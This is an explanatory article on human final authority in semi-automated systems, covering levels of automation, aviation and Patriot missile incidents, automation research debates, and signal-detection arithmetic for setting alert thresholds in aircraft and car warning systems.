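# Human final authority in semi-automated systems: advice, autonomy and the design of alerts

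## What it means to advise and leave the decision to a person

Many machines detect a danger, or work out a course of action, and then leave the last step to a person. An airliner's collision-avoidance unit instructs the pilots to climb, and they move the controls. Prescribing software flags two drugs that should not be taken together, and the doctor decides whether to sign the order anyway. Such systems are semi-automated because the machine does only part of the job. The person who does the rest can usually accept, ignore or cancel what the machine proposes, and this power is called human final authority. Aviation psychologists did much of the early thinking about it, from about 1950 on, and the same questions now come up in cars, trains and hospitals.

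### One car, four designs

European law now requires some form of speed assistance in new cars. Suppose a car reads the speed limit from road signs and a stored map. Its maker can use that number in four ways. The dashboard can show it. The car can sound a warning whenever it exceeds the limit. The accelerator pedal can stiffen at the limit, so the driver has to press noticeably harder to keep accelerating. Or the engine can deliver no more power once the car reaches the limit, however hard the driver presses.

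A car with the display or the warning has an advisory system, which informs, warns or recommends but does not carry out the action itself. If the driver does nothing, the car continues at the same speed. The warning sound is an alert, which is any signal by which a machine calls for an operator's attention or action. The stiff pedal is harder to classify because the machine acts by pushing back against the driver's foot, but the driver can push harder. An action that cancels or overcomes the machine's is an override. A limit that yields to enough force or to a deliberate act is a soft limit. The engine that gives no more power imposes a hard limit, which the driver cannot exceed.

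Final authority is the power to decide what happens when the operator and the machine disagree. If a driver wants to go 70 km/h and the car has read a speed limit of 50, a hard limit holds the car at 50. With a display, a warning or a stiffer accelerator pedal, the driver can still go 70, so even a machine that acts on the pedal can leave the person in charge.

Whether an off switch gives a person final authority depends on when they can use it. A driver who can turn the limiter off with a thumb has final authority while driving, but one who must first park and go through a menu has it only before the trip. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of air traffic control, defines a machine's authority as the power to carry out functions that the operator cannot override. Its example is the envelope protection of the Airbus A320, software that keeps the pilot from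 flying outside a preset range of conditions. The crew can remove this protection only by turning off certain flight control computers. On the MD-11 and the Boeing 777, the corresponding limits are soft, meaning that the pilot can override them.

Researchers have drawn up numbered scales with many more steps than these four, but the distinction between automating control and automating monitoring also matters. *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980) points out that a warning system is automation too, because it automates monitoring, while an autopilot automates control. A designer can automate one a great deal and the other very little. The speed warning monitors a driver who controls the car, whereas cruise control takes over the speed and leaves the driver to monitor the machine. The driver has final authority in both cases, but people are much worse at monitoring the machine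 than at controlling the car.

### Authority, responsibility and effective control

The law can hold a person responsible for a result even if that person did not have final authority, meaning the power to determine it. If the camera misreads a sign and the driver passes a police radar at 70 in a 50 zone, the driver will very likely get the fine, whichever of the four designs the maker chose.

Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA memorandum, argued that aviation should keep authority and responsibility together. American regulations give the pilot in command essentially unlimited authority to meet the ultimate responsibility for the flight, and a designer who limits that authority may leave the pilot unable to meet that responsibility. Billings gave the example of a type of electronic engine controller, which he called insubordinate automation, that cut an engine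 to idle when it sensed an overspeed, whether or not the other engines were running. The crew could not lock the feature out.

A person may also have authority and responsibility without effective control, which requires the information, time, skill and means to use that authority. In November 1976 a Texas International DC-9 was taking off from Denver, at about 150 knots and with its nose coming up, when the stall warning went off. The control column shook and clacked, as it should when the wings are about to lose lift. Airspeed and pitch were normal, and both pilots had met spurious stall warnings on takeoff before. Wiener and Curry describe a split-second choice between stopping, which almost certainly meant an accident, and carrying on in an aircraft that might not fly. The pilots stopped and overran the runway, severely damaging the aircraft and injuring some passengers. They had kept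 full authority over the decision but had no time to do better than guess.

The crew of Qantas Flight 32 had no more formal authority than the Denver pilots, but they had time. An engine of their Airbus A380 burst after takeoff from Singapore in November 2010, and debris damaged many of the aircraft's systems. Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, recount how the crew worked through a flood of alerts for more than 90 minutes. Each alert came with actions to perform, often repeating earlier ones, while a fuel leak put the aircraft increasingly out of balance. Eventually the crew set the list aside, worked out which systems still functioned, and used that knowledge to plan a successful landing.

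### The four outcomes of an alert

An alert can be right or wrong, and so can silence, which makes four outcomes. A hit is an alert when the hazard is present, such as a speed warning at 60 in a 50 zone. A miss is silence when the hazard is present, which can happen if a hedge hides the speed limit sign. A false alarm is an alert when there is no hazard, as when the camera picks up the limit for an exit lane and the car warns a driver who is within the law. Correct silence, with no hazard and no alert, covers most of an ordinary drive. Drivers also complain of nuisance alerts, which are correct but of no use at that moment, such as a warning that sounds when the driver has already begun to brake.

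Operators can depend on such a machine in two ways: compliance, which is following its alerts and recommendations, and reliance, which is assuming that all is well while it is silent. Both are sensible with a good machine. But compliance can lead to a commission error, in which the operator follows wrong advice such as a false alarm, and reliance can lead to an omission error, in which the operator overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it.

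The Denver takeoff was a commission error, though it is hard to blame anyone for it. As examples of omission errors, Billings cites the takeoffs of a Northwest MD-82 at Detroit and a Delta 727 at Dallas. Both aircraft had a device to warn the crew if they tried to take off in the wrong configuration. Both crews apparently skipped the configuration check that their procedures required, and neither device gave a warning. Airlines had introduced these devices as a backup, but Billings thought crews had come to rely on them as the primary defence after years of dependable service.

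Pilots also disregard alerts that are true. In July 1978 an Allegheny BAC 1-11 was coming in to land at Rochester, New York, when its ground-proximity warning, which sounds when an aircraft closes on the ground dangerously, went off three times. The captain carried on, crossed the runway threshold at 184 knots, 61 above the reference speed, and ran off the far end. A pilot readier to obey the warning would have abandoned the landing. But a pilot who obeys every alert without checking it would also stop on the runway at Denver, so telling crews to trust their warnings more, or to trust them less, only trades one kind of accident for the other. To reduce both, the designer has to make the alerts more accurate or give the operator a way to check them.

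### Where the principle comes from

The usual starting point is a list in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951). Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, ten psychologists whom the American aviation authorities had asked to plan research on air traffic control, compared people with the machines of the day. They judged people better at noticing faint lights and sounds, seeing patterns, improvising, storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying great force smoothly, doing repetitive work and calculating. Some entries are out of date (few people would now rate human memory above a computer's), but the list is easy to read as a reason for leaving judgment to the person.

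The same report described people as "extremely poor monitors" and suggested that machines should do the monitoring instead. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind it, warned in the foreword that readers might dispute both points. He thought research could settle the question.

By 1980 microprocessors could do most of what pilots did, and Wiener and Curry argued that designers should ask whether to automate a task rather than whether they could. They expected the pilot to keep making the decisions even in the most automated cockpit. If an airliner had to divert, for instance, the equipment might list the candidate airports with their weather, runways and fuel prices, and the captain would choose. Of the reasons they gave (complexity, the cost of software, legal liability and social pressure), only complexity has much to do with who would choose better.

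*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial process plants, and later authors often return to its argument. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves them an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody knew how to automate. One of these is taking over when the automatic system fails. This requires skills that operators lose while the machine does the work. It also requires a feel for the current state of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but an operator who has to step in suddenly has no time to do so. Bainbridge therefore observed that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training operators.

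Billings tried to turn such worries into requirements, starting from the axiom that the human operator bears ultimate responsibility for safety. The operator must therefore be in command. To command, the operator needs an active role, whether flying the aircraft directly or managing the people and machines that do. To stay involved, the operator needs a continuing flow of information about the flight, including what the automation is doing. The automation must therefore behave predictably, since a pilot can recognise a failure only by knowing what normal behaviour looks like. Billings also wanted person and machine to monitor each other, because people fail too, and each to have information about the other's intent.

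His most important word is "involved". A pilot who holds a veto but has had nothing to do for six hours is formally in command but not involved, and so fails the second requirement.

### The case for the person and the case against

The practical reason for leaving the decision with a person is that machines fail outside the conditions their designers had in mind. The National Research Council argued that no designer can foresee everything that may happen in a complex environment, so somebody with experience and judgment has to cope with the rest. Billings described an advanced wide-body airliner that needed an abrupt 50-degree banked turn to avoid a collision, and several crews who saved their aircraft by exceeding the legal load limits, which caused some damage. Limits that pilots could not override would have prevented those recoveries. *Flight to the Future* and Billings both treat human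 flexibility as a resource. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) goes further and argues that few of the usual remedies, whether training, procedures or automation, would work at all without the variability in human performance that they are supposed to control.

A person with final authority is supposed to handle failures that the machine's designers did not plan for, but can make them worse. In March 1979, a twin-engine Nord 262 left Los Angeles with a device meant to detect a failed engine and adjust its propeller automatically, so that no pilot could shut down the wrong engine in a panic. A broken hose in the sensing mechanism set the device off on a healthy engine. The crew then shut down the other engine, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific.

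Another reason is that someone must answer for the result. Bainbridge remarks that the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component, and Wiener and Curry rule out crewless airliners on social and political grounds, while granting that engineers might be able to build them. This argument holds even if the person performs no better than the machine, but it requires that the person have effective control. Holding pilots answerable for outcomes they had no time to influence does little more than give the public someone to blame.

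A person with final authority may not notice that a decision is needed. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments from around 1950 which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. In December 1972 the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami became absorbed in a landing-gear light that had failed to come on. They did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged or that the aircraft was descending, and they flew it into the ground on a clear night. The cockpit recorder picked up an altitude alert during the descent. A person may also respond too slowly. Bainbridge concluded that a process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers cannot supply one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

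The deeper objection is that a veto may be nominal. If a computer makes a decision because it can weigh more factors than the operator, faster and more accurately, the operator cannot check in real time whether it decided correctly and can only judge whether the answer looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. She also mentions a study in which performance got worse with a computer's help because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. Her source was a conference talk, so the evidence is thin. One of Billings's guidelines was "Assume that pilots will rely on reliable automation, because they will." He proposed that automation should wait for the pilot's consent before it acts, but admitted that nobody knew how to keep the consent from becoming perfunctory.

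How far these objections apply is partly an empirical question. In *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013), Christopher Wickens calls the conventional view elegant but perhaps too simple. That view is that more automation improves routine performance but makes people worse at stepping in when it fails, partly because they become complacent and partly because they remember actions poorly when they did not generate them. In a study he and others reported in 2010, a higher degree of automation improved routine work without necessarily harming the response to failure. He suspects that this is due to clear displays and to training that teaches people how the automation works and to expect it to fail.

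## Scales that separate advice from autonomous action

Describing a higher degree of automation, as Wickens does, requires a way to rank machines by how much they do. Most researchers start from a ranking that comes from undersea robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how a remote operator might control a submersible's sensors and mechanical arms with a computer's help. At their MIT laboratory, an operator could program an experimental arm to unscrew a nut. The arm turned the nut, tugged at it, and kept turning as long as the tug met more than a set resistance. The operator could stop the arm with a button or take over by pulling on the control stick.

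### Ten levels, and the step from approval to veto

People then tended to call a system either automated or not, and *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later textbook, explains that Sheridan and Verplank proposed their levels to counter that habit. In paraphrase, the levels for a single decision are:

1. The person decides what to do, and the computer at most carries out the instruction.
2. The computer works out the options.
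3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not perform it.
5. The computer selects an action and performs it if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
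9. The computer does the whole job and reports only if it judges that the person should know.
10. The computer also judges whether to do the job at all.

Levels 2 to 4 describe advisory systems. At level 5 the machine can perform the action but has to wait for permission. From level 7 up it acts without waiting or giving advance notice.

The person can prevent the action at both level 5 and level 6, but the levels differ in what happens if the person does nothing. Suppose a drug pump calculates that a patient needs a lower dose. At level 5, it displays the new dose and waits for a nurse to confirm. At level 6, it displays the new dose and switches to it after 30 seconds unless the nurse cancels. If the nurse is at another bed, the level 5 pump continues with the old dose and the level 6 pump changes it. Which is safer depends on whether a wrong change would do more harm than a missed one.

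The veto also has a deadline. The nurse has to notice the message, look up the patient's record, decide and press the button. If this takes 40 seconds and the deadline is 30, the nurse can't veto in time. The 1978 wording, "in plenty of time", rules this out. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated level 6 as giving the person a restricted time to veto, which is closer to how such machines work but drops the requirement that the person have enough time to use the veto.

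### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The crew of an American Patriot battery, which fires missiles at incoming aircraft and missiles, can set the system to wait for their command before it fires or to fire automatically unless they stop it. The same battery can therefore require human approval or allow only a human veto. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing all three airmen aboard. One was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March, and the other was a US Navy F/A-18, shot down on 2 April.

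In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry into the Tornado reported that the battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its flight path fitted the criteria. Those criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and nobody had narrowed them to the ones Iraq might have. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request for identification, probably because of a power fault. The battery's crew had a poor picture of who else was in the air because their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little time spent on false alarms. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft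 as its path changed.

By the board's account, the crew chose to fire, which counts as approval on the ten-level scale. This gave them hardly more effective control than a veto would have, because they could not independently check the classification and had a strong reason not to wait. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005 and described its operating protocol as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software. Such a protocol suits a heavy missile attack, but in this war there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control. A rule that the crew must press the button would not have achieved this, and the board expected the change to require new software, displays and training.

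Some experimental evidence supports keeping the person in the firing decision, though for a different benefit. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared a manual condition with two automated ones. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target while the pilot controlled weapon release; under full automation, the pilot gave up weapon release too. Tracking was less accurate in the manual condition than in either automated one. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation, and the paper concludes that they should keep control of weapon release. This suggests that having something to decide kept them more alert. It does not show whether an alert pilot would have caught a misidentified target, the error that killed the Tornado's crew.

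### Four stages

A single scale also doesn't show which part of the work the machine has taken over. The Patriot's crew still decided whether to fire, but they relied on the system to identify the target. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided automation into four stages, modelled on how people process information: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. In a hospital, a monitor draws attention to an abnormal reading (acquisition), software combines several readings into a diagnosis (analysis), a program recommends a treatment (selection), and an infusion pump delivers it (action).

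Each stage has its own range of levels, which a designer can set separately. For example, a doctor may choose the treatment unaided after a fully automatic diagnosis, or a system may choose the treatment automatically after a doctor makes the diagnosis. Parasuraman and colleagues offered this model as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. The 1978 scale was less ambitious. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* says that its levels were never meant to guide design, and Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken them more seriously than expected.

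A collision warning that gains automatic braking shows how the grid works. Suppose a car is travelling at 54 km/h, or 15 metres per second, towards a stationary lorry 30 metres ahead. A radar or camera measures the distance and the closing speed, which is acquisition. Dividing one by the other gives two seconds to impact, which is analysis. The maker can stop there or continue:

| Version | Acquire | Analyse | Select | Carry out |
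|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance display | car | driver | driver | driver |
| Warning tone | car | car | driver | driver |
| Warning that reads "BRAKE" | car | car | car suggests, driver decides | driver |
| Brake boost, which adds force when the driver presses too gently | car | car | driver | driver and car |
| Automatic emergency braking | car | car | car | car |

The sensor and the calculation can be identical in the last four rows. A driver who needs a second and a half to react to the tone travels another 22.5 metres before braking, which leaves 7.5 metres. At a hard deceleration of 7 metres per second squared the car needs about 16, so it hits the lorry, though at a lower speed. A car that brakes by itself at 30 metres stops with room to spare. (These are round numbers for a dry road, and real systems differ in when they warn and brake.)

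On the ten-level scale, this braking is closest to level 7, since the car acts first and the driver finds out by feeling the seat belt pull. Many cars let the driver cancel the braking by steering or pressing the accelerator. The scale doesn't include an override that comes after the action has begun, because it describes one discrete decision, and braking lasts a second or two.

### Where the SAE levels draw the line

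The best-known scale for cars comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and runs from 0 to 5. At Level 1 the car either steers or controls its speed, and at Level 2 it does both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 it does all the driving under certain conditions, and the driver must take over when prompted. At Level 4 it needs no driver within a limited area or set of conditions, and at Level 5 it needs none anywhere.

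The important boundary in the SAE scale is between Levels 2 and 3, and it concerns who watches the road. The car already acts at Level 1, but Level 0 also includes cars with systems that act, because the standard rates only systems that perform part of the driving continuously. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that the 2016 version excludes automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both intervene in braking or steering. All the versions of the collision system in the table above therefore leave the car at Level 0, so a buyer can't tell from the SAE level whether the car would warn of the lorry or brake for it.

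Level 2 driving fits awkwardly on the older scale. The car steers without asking for the driver's approval, but the driver can overrule it at any moment and so has a kind of permanent veto. However, the car does not usually signal what it is about to do, let alone well in advance, so the driver has to judge from the road when to use the veto.

### Does more automation cost more when it fails?

To guide design, the scales should predict something about how people perform with a machine. Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested this in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted one system as more automated than another if it had a higher level at the same stage, automated a later stage, or both. They ranked manual work 0, the least automated system 1, and so on.

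This rule cannot rank every pair. In the table above, the "BRAKE" message does more than the brake boost at the selection stage but less at the action stage, so neither ranks as more automated overall. Onnasch and colleagues acknowledged the problem and reported that none of their 18 experiments contained such a pair.

They then ranked the results within each experiment, treating two conditions as tied unless they differed by a statistically significant amount, and correlated the two sets of ranks using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1. The average tau across the experiments was 0.51 for routine performance, so people and machine together did better with more automation. It was −0.34 for performance after the automation had failed completely and people had to do the task by hand. Situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what is going on and what will happen next, also fell with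 more automation (−0.29). Workload fell too (−0.24), but not by a statistically significant amount. Wickens had named this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying about trees that the higher they are, the farther they fall.

For advisory systems, the most important claim is that the drawbacks of automation seem most likely to appear once it moves from supporting the analysis of information to supporting the choice of action. A plausible reason is that operators must understand the situation to choose an action themselves, but can accept a recommended one without understanding it. If this is right, a machine that recommends actions is already past that boundary, even if a person carries out every action, while the warning tone in the car is not.

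The analysis is limited because it uses ranks, which show the direction of an effect but little about its size, so a loss of half a second can count as much as a crash. Not every experiment measured every outcome. The failures were complete breakdowns after a period of reliable service, not wrong advice from a machine that kept working. Results also conflicted between experiments. In Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), one of the 18, situation awareness rose with the degree of automation (0.60 on the same measure).

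### The power-plant studies

Jamieson and Skraaning found that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students. In one of the four, military personnel did a task outside their expertise, and in another they scheduled work in an imagined future system. The third, with air traffic controllers, found no effect of the degree of automation on any of six measures. The fourth, with airline pilots, found better routine performance with more automation but provided no data on failure.

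The two added results of their own to these. Licensed nuclear operators worked through complex scenarios in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room, with four levels of automation for the plant's procedures. More automation changed neither routine performance nor workload. It raised situation awareness, contrary to the pooled trend. This effect was large, with the level of automation accounting for about 30 per cent of the variation left after other factors. The comparison did not cover performance after a failure, so it tested only part of the lumberjack prediction.

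Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts had been growing for some time. Their 2018 slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, subtitled "Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment", list a series of automation experiments between 1997 and 2004, most of them in the simulator of the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a fuller test, with expert operators in a full-scope simulator, which did not find the predicted trade-off between performance in routine work and performance during failures.

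Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied at once in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They accepted that the degree of automation had shown no effect in this study but argued that its simulation, measures and results were too limited to count against their model. The objection has some merit, because a study that finds no difference shows little unless it could have detected one, and licensed operators are hard to recruit in large numbers. But the reply does not supply the missing evidence from working professionals. The debate has since moved to what should count as an automation failure. Skraaning and Jamieson draw on airline accidents in which the failures were more complex than a machine simply stopping.

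Some practitioners have given up on levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a report for the American aviation authority on airlines that had written a strict hierarchy of levels into their policies. Pilots combined the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight computer in ways that fitted no single order, and several airlines dropped the hierarchy and let crews choose the combination that suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, the speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody did. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, thinks that researchers can address such concerns about using the trade-off model in design by simplifying it in some respects and elaborating it in others.

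Jamieson and Skraaning grant that the pooled findings may support valid predictions for simple work environments. It is therefore reasonable to expect the lumberjack effect in a task that a newcomer can learn in a few hours, but whether it occurs in a control room is an open question. A designer of power-plant software has no good reason to assume that operators will be better prepared for the failure of a system that only advises than for the failure of one that acts.

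### Control and automation as separate dimensions

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that using a single scale from human control to full automation has misled designers, including those who drew up the SAE levels, because any increase in automation on that scale counts as a loss of human control. He proposes two axes, one for human control and one for automation, so that a device can be high on both. A surgical robot, for example, automates a good deal and lets the surgeon make more precise cuts than an unaided hand could.

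The other three corners are also useful. Airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers combine high automation with low human control because nobody has time to intervene. Playing the piano combines high human control with low automation, which people prefer, and a mousetrap is low on both. Shneiderman also identifies a danger at each extreme. His example of excessive automation is MCAS, the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX, which depended on a single sensor and was missing from the manual. Excessive human control lets a drunk driver start the car, which a breath-test lock on the ignition prevents.

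He is right about whole activities. A camera that sets its own focus and exposure leaves the photographer freer to concentrate on the picture. For any single decision, though, more automation still means less human control. If the camera sets the exposure automatically, the photographer does not set it, and if an airbag fires by itself, no person decides whether it should. His criticism is therefore a reason not to use the ten levels to rate a whole aircraft or car, but they can still be used to describe single decisions, as Sheridan and Verplank intended.

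Some systems are still hard to place on a chart with two axes. Shneiderman lists defensive weapons among the devices that must act too fast for human control, but also cites the Patriot shootdowns as a disaster of excessive autonomy. Both descriptions fit, because a battery's proper place on the chart depends on the war it is in. It has to react quickly under heavy missile attack, but needs a human check when many friendly aircraft are flying nearby.

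### Designing for interdependence

*Coactive Design* (Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) starts from the ways the person and the machine depend on each other, even when each has its own task, rather than from the division of labour. The designer breaks the joint job into small parts, lists the abilities each part requires, and notes for each ability whether the person or the machine has it alone, needs help, or lacks it. Some dependence is unavoidable, as when a robot cannot recognise a valve and a person must point it out. Other dependence is optional, as when a robot can usually find the valve but a person could catch its occasional mistakes. A design that supports only unavoidable dependence fails when the robot makes such a mistake.

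Supporting both requires each party to observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it. In the car with automatic braking, the designer would have to consider whether the driver can see that the car has detected the lorry, whether the driver knows when it will brake, and whether a touch on the accelerator will reliably stop the braking. Much of this resembles what Billings asked of cockpits in 1991, but the method adds value by making the designer go through the job part by part. Shneiderman also dislikes a single scale, but he rejects the idea of the computer as a partner in joint work. He wants designers to treat it as a tool, partly to keep human responsibility clear.

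The interdependence approach would have exposed the crew's problem in the Tornado case earlier than a level number could, because its first step is to find out what the crew need from the computer and other units to judge a classification. But it does not settle who prevails when the person and the computer disagree, or what happens if the person does nothing, so someone still has to choose between approval and veto.

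Making a machine observable may not always be enough. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested displays that show operators what the automation is doing. The displays appeared to help when the automation controlled individual components of a complex system, but a third experiment did not reproduce the benefit for automation that took over carrying out procedures.

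## Setting the threshold at which a machine raises an alert

Every alerting system needs a rule for deciding when to sound an alert from imperfect evidence. Radar researchers faced this problem when they had to tell an aircraft's echo from random noise on a screen. They developed signal detection theory, which was complete on paper by 1954, and psychologists immediately adopted it to study human perception. Hansman's MIT lecture *Information & Signal Detection Theory* treats it as the basis of alerting in general.

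### Evidence, noise and the threshold

A hypothetical fire detector in an aircraft's engine bay gives readings that average 100 when there is no fire and 130 when there is one. Hot weather, air leaks and electrical noise scatter the readings around each average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The two curves overlap, so a reading of 118 could occur with or without a fire.

The designer has to choose a threshold, the reading above which the alarm sounds. Each choice fixes two error rates, the share of fires that the detector misses and the share of fire-free checks that set it off:

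| Threshold | Fires missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 115 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 120 | 15.9% | 2.3% |

Lowering the threshold from 115 to 110 prevents about two-thirds of the misses and more than doubles the false alarms. Raising it to 120 does the reverse. Moving the threshold cannot reduce both errors, because a lower threshold triggers alerts for more readings from both curves.

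Greater sensitivity would reduce both error rates. In the theory, sensitivity is d' (pronounced "d-prime"), the distance between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which here is 30/10 = 3. At a d' of zero, the curves coincide and the alarm carries no information. If the designer adds a second sensor, with errors independent of the first, and averages the two readings, the standard deviation falls to about 7.1 and d' rises to 4.2. With the threshold still at 115, both error rates drop from 6.7% to 1.7%.

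Engineers often plot the false alarm rate along the bottom of a graph and the detection rate up the side. Each sensor has its own curve, and changing the threshold moves the system along it. A better sensor's curve runs closer to the upper left corner, where the alarm detects every fire and never sounds without one.

### What the best threshold depends on

The best point on the curve depends on how common the hazard is and on what each of the four outcomes (hit, miss, false alarm and correct silence) is worth. The rule is easiest to state as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a reading is if there is a fire than if there is not. In the example the ratio is 1 at a reading of 115, about 4.5 at 120 and about 90 at 130. If p is the probability of a fire before the detector takes its reading, the alarm should sound when the likelihood ratio exceeds

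(1 − p)/p × (value of correct silence + cost of false alarm)/(value of hit + cost of miss)

The first fraction is the odds against a fire. If one check in 1,000 coincides with a fire, the odds are 999 to 1, and the reading has to be strong enough to overcome them. The top of the second fraction is the designer's loss from a false alarm, which is the benefit of leaving the crew undisturbed plus the harm of disturbing them for nothing. The bottom is the designer's loss from staying silent during a fire. The formula follows from comparing the expected value of an alert with that of silence, given the reading.

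If a missed fire and a false alarm are equally serious, the alarm should sound only when the ratio reaches 999, which happens at a reading of about 138. That reading is above the average for a real fire, and the detector would miss almost four fires in five. If a missed fire is 999 times as serious as a false alarm, the two fractions cancel and the threshold returns to 115. Designers of safety-critical systems tend to treat misses as far more serious than false alarms, so they set low thresholds.

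The consequences of a false alarm can also change during a flight. In the cruise, a false fire alarm leads the crew to run a checklist and perhaps divert. On takeoff, it may lead them to stop at high speed, as the false stall warning did at Denver. Hansman uses engine fire alerts as an example both of false alarms with serious consequences on takeoff and of alerts that the aircraft suppresses during that phase.

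In practice, nobody has the numbers the formula requires. A designer can estimate the cost of one unnecessary diversion, but a false alarm also makes the crew a little less ready to believe the next alarm, and the size of this effect depends on how many false alarms they have already had. The formula treats each alert as if it were the only one, so a threshold calculated this way will probably be too low for a system that people use for years.

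### Why most alerts about rare hazards are false

The operator hears an alert and wants to know how likely it is to be true. This is the positive predictive value, and it can be low even when both error rates are low. Call the detection rate H and the false alarm rate F. Out of all situations, a share p × H produce a true alert and a share (1 − p) × F produce a false one. By Bayes's rule, the share of alerts that are true is

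p × H / (p × H + (1 − p) × F)

Suppose a hazard is present in one of every 1,000 situations, and a detector catches 99% of hazards and gives a false alarm in 1% of safe situations. That is an excellent detector, with a d' of about 4.7. In 100,000 situations there are 100 hazards, and it catches 99 of them. There are also 99,900 safe situations, and it sounds in 999 of those. The operator hears 1,098 alerts, of which 99, or 9%, are true. The same detector gives very different results if the hazard is more or less common:

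| Hazard present in | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 situations | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |

Catching the last 1% of hazards would hardly change the positive predictive value of 9%, but cutting false alarms tenfold, to 0.1% of safe situations, would raise it to about 50%. With the fire detector's threshold at 115, only about one alert in 73 would be true, yet 115 is the best setting if a missed fire is 999 times as serious as a false alarm. A low positive predictive value therefore does not prove that somebody set the threshold badly.

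Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) applied this reasoning to cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Engineers by then had cheap radars, low-noise sensors and good algorithms for detecting particular kinds of crash. Even so, they argued, collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of warnings would come before a real one, and drivers dislike false warnings. In a review of how people use and misuse automation, Parasuraman and Riley found that operators commonly stop using a system because of false alarms, which often occur because nobody considered the base rate (how common the hazard is) when setting the threshold.

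The arithmetic is correct, but its result depends on what counts as a true alert. If a warning is true only when a crash would otherwise have followed, nearly all warnings are false, because drivers avoid nearly all crashes unaided. If it is true whenever the driver needs to brake hard, the base rate and the share of true alerts are both far higher. The result also depends on what counts as a "situation". A radar that checks the road ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so a false alarm on 1% of them would mean 360 false alarms an hour and make the car unbearable. Designers therefore need to know the number of false alerts per hour or per trip, not just the percentage.

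### When to warn a driver about a stopped car

A fire detector has to determine whether a hazard exists now, while a collision warning has to predict a crash. Even if the radar measures the distance to the car ahead perfectly, whether there will be a crash depends on what both drivers do next. Hansman separates internal hazards, such as fire or low oil pressure, from external ones, such as traffic and terrain, for which the designer must model the vehicle's path and the person's response. An alert about an external hazard is too late if the crash happens anyway, and too early if the operator would have avoided the crash without help.

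The latest useful moment is simple to calculate. A car travels at 31 metres per second, about 112 km/h, towards a stopped car. Assume that the driver takes 1.5 seconds to start braking after the warning and then slows by 6 metres per second every second. With v for speed, t for reaction time and a for braking rate, the distance needed is

v × t + v²/(2a) = 31 × 1.5 + 31²/(2 × 6) = 46.5 + 80.1 ≈ 127 metres

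At 31 metres per second, a car needs the warning 4.1 seconds before impact. If the vehicle ahead is moving at a steady speed, the relevant speed is the closing speed. A car doing 31 metres per second behind a lorry doing 21 closes at 10 metres per second, so it needs the warning only 23 metres away, or 2.3 seconds before impact.

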